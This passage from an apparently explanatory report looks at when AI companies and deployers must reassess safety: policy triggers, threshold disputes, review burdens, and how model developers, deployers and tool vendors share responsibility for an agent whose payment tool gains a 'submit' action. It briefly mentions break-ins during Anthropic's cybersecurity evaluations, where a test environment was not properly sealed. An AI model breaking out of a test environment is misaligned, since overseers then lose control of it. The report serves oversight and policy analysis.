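| OpenAI (Version 2) | An agent, including one used only internally, substantially extends what AI can do | Model and tools |
| OpenAI (Version 2) | Deployment conditions change so much that existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Place of deployment, safeguards and possibly tools |
| OpenAI (Version 2) | A minor update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Model |

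None of these triggers mentions a change made by an outside tool provider. OpenAI's rule on deployment conditions comes closest, because its examples include "significant new features", and a new tool in ChatGPT could be one. But the examples describe OpenAI's own decisions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights.

Anthropic's rule for safeguards is also less demanding than the others in the table. The company can usually disclose a noteworthy change in its next Risk Report, though it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July. If the next one took the full six months, the public might not learn about a safeguard that changed on 16 July until mid-February, seven months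 later. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the reports but said that even a one-month gap now seems long.

The policies also change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, one of which revised the rule for separate analyses. Anyone who relies on a company's reassessment triggers has to check which version is in force.

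### Disputes about whether a trigger has been met

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Most policies did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development. The scores do not measure how the companies behave. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their policies.

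The newer versions still leave most decisions to the companies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises the new governance section as thin and finds limited external accountability.

Even a carefully defined threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if, among other things, the pace of progress in AI capabilities doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR, which had access to non-public data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

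Five days after that review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build, not on its current ones. In the document accompanying its newest model, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but the difference affects whether an outside review is required. The policy requires one for any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model that has crossed the threshold. For other Risk Reports, an outside review is required only if the oversight trust requests one.

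Mowshowitz expects AI companies to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. He thinks a company will probably find a way around the rule if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, and will probably act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing one. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because commitments are meant to prevent rationalisation under pressure.

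The consequences of meeting a trigger have also become more flexible. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace.

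Companies can still delay a release voluntarily. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop stronger protections. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### Broad triggers and narrow ones

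The case for narrow triggers is that reviewers have limited time. If an agent uses 20 servers, their registry records are likely to change about nine times a month, and most of the changes are probably harmless. If the agent had to stop for a five-day review after every change, a month's reviews would take 45 days, so it would hardly ever run. If the company blocked only the server that had changed, it would lose 45 of 600 server-days a month, or 7.5%. But about three servers would account for all nine changes, and each would be unavailable half the time.

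A broad trigger can also make an agent less safe. If a customer has to finish a review before installing a vendor's security fix, the customer keeps running the flawed version until then. Reviewing a stream of harmless changes can also lead to approval fatigue.

Narrow triggers can miss changes that call for reassessment. A rule that applies only to new models, or to tools the developer adds, would have missed both of the vendor's possible changes to `draft_payment`. Requiring reassessment after any "material" change doesn't solve this, because someone has to examine a change to tell whether it is material, and the vendor could have labelled even `submit` a minor update.

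Separating the duty to notice a change from the duty to reassess the whole system would resolve part of this dispute. Software can compare every definition with the approved one, and a person can spend a few minutes on each difference. Only changes that could move money, expose data or widen access would then require a full reassessment. The EU Code similarly requires frequent light tests and less frequent full assessments, and it lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A fix that only makes a model safer would not normally require a new Model Report before release, because it does not undermine the case for the model's safety.

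Whether use may continue can also depend on the risk. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic resumed most of its paused reinforcement learning with a new monitoring classifier before it had checked everything, but kept some high-risk environments paused until someone could review them by hand. The purchasing company could likewise block `draft_payment` at once and let the agent keep looking up suppliers.

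In the remaining cases, the harm a mistake could do should determine whether a company reviews a change before or after allowing it. If a tool only reads the weather, the company can reasonably allow the change and review it later. For a tool that can send payments, a day's delay for review will usually do less harm than an error.

### When the developer, deployer and tool provider differ

Three parties share control of the purchasing agent. An AI company developed the model, the manufacturer deploys the agent, and the vendor provides the payment tool. Each learns about different changes first and can stop different things.

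| Party | Learns first about | Can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | New model versions and changes to the model's safeguards | The release of a model |
| Deployer | New uses, credentials and combinations of tools | The agent's access to a tool |
| Tool provider | Changes to the tool's code, defaults and parameters | The update itself |

Only the vendor knew about `submit` in advance, but it had no reason to think the change was dangerous because it didn't know that the manufacturer's safety case relied on drafts staying drafts. The manufacturer knew that but didn't know about the update, and the model developer knew about neither.

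FDA device rules and the vehicle regulation avoid much of this problem by making one company responsible for the whole product. If a supplier changes the software in a car's brakes, the car's manufacturer must assess the update before it reaches the vehicle. No one has the same responsibility for an agent and the remote tools it uses.

The EU Code covers only part of the gap. A model company that sells an agent built on its own model must monitor the model as part of that agent. When other companies build the agent, the model company must document how the model is integrated only "insofar as the Signatory is aware", and must tell those companies how to report serious incidents. Tool vendors have no duties under the chapter.

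The AI Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. The provider of such a system and the suppliers of its tools and components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Most free and open-source tools are exempt. The Act also allows a form of advance approval for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment do not require a new assessment. An agent that pays a factory's invoices would probably not be high-risk, so its owner would have to negotiate similar terms itself.

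The deployer is best placed to give the overall guarantee, because only it knows which model, tools and credentials it has combined, and it can cut off a tool immediately. But it needs information from the tool vendor and the model developer. The manufacturer could ask its vendor for two weeks' notice of any change to what a payment tool can do, including its defaults, and for access to the new version on a dummy account. It could also ask the model developer for notice before it changes or retires a model.

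Shared responsibility for safety can also mean that nobody checks carefully. Anthropic and Irregular both had reason to verify that their test environment was sealed, and neither did so carefully. A contract should therefore specify who must test each assumption and by what date.

A small customer may have little power to negotiate such terms, and thousands of public MCP servers come from developers who have no contract with their users. The customer then has to rely on its own controls. For example, the manufacturer's separate bank account limits the loss whether or not the vendor sends a notice.
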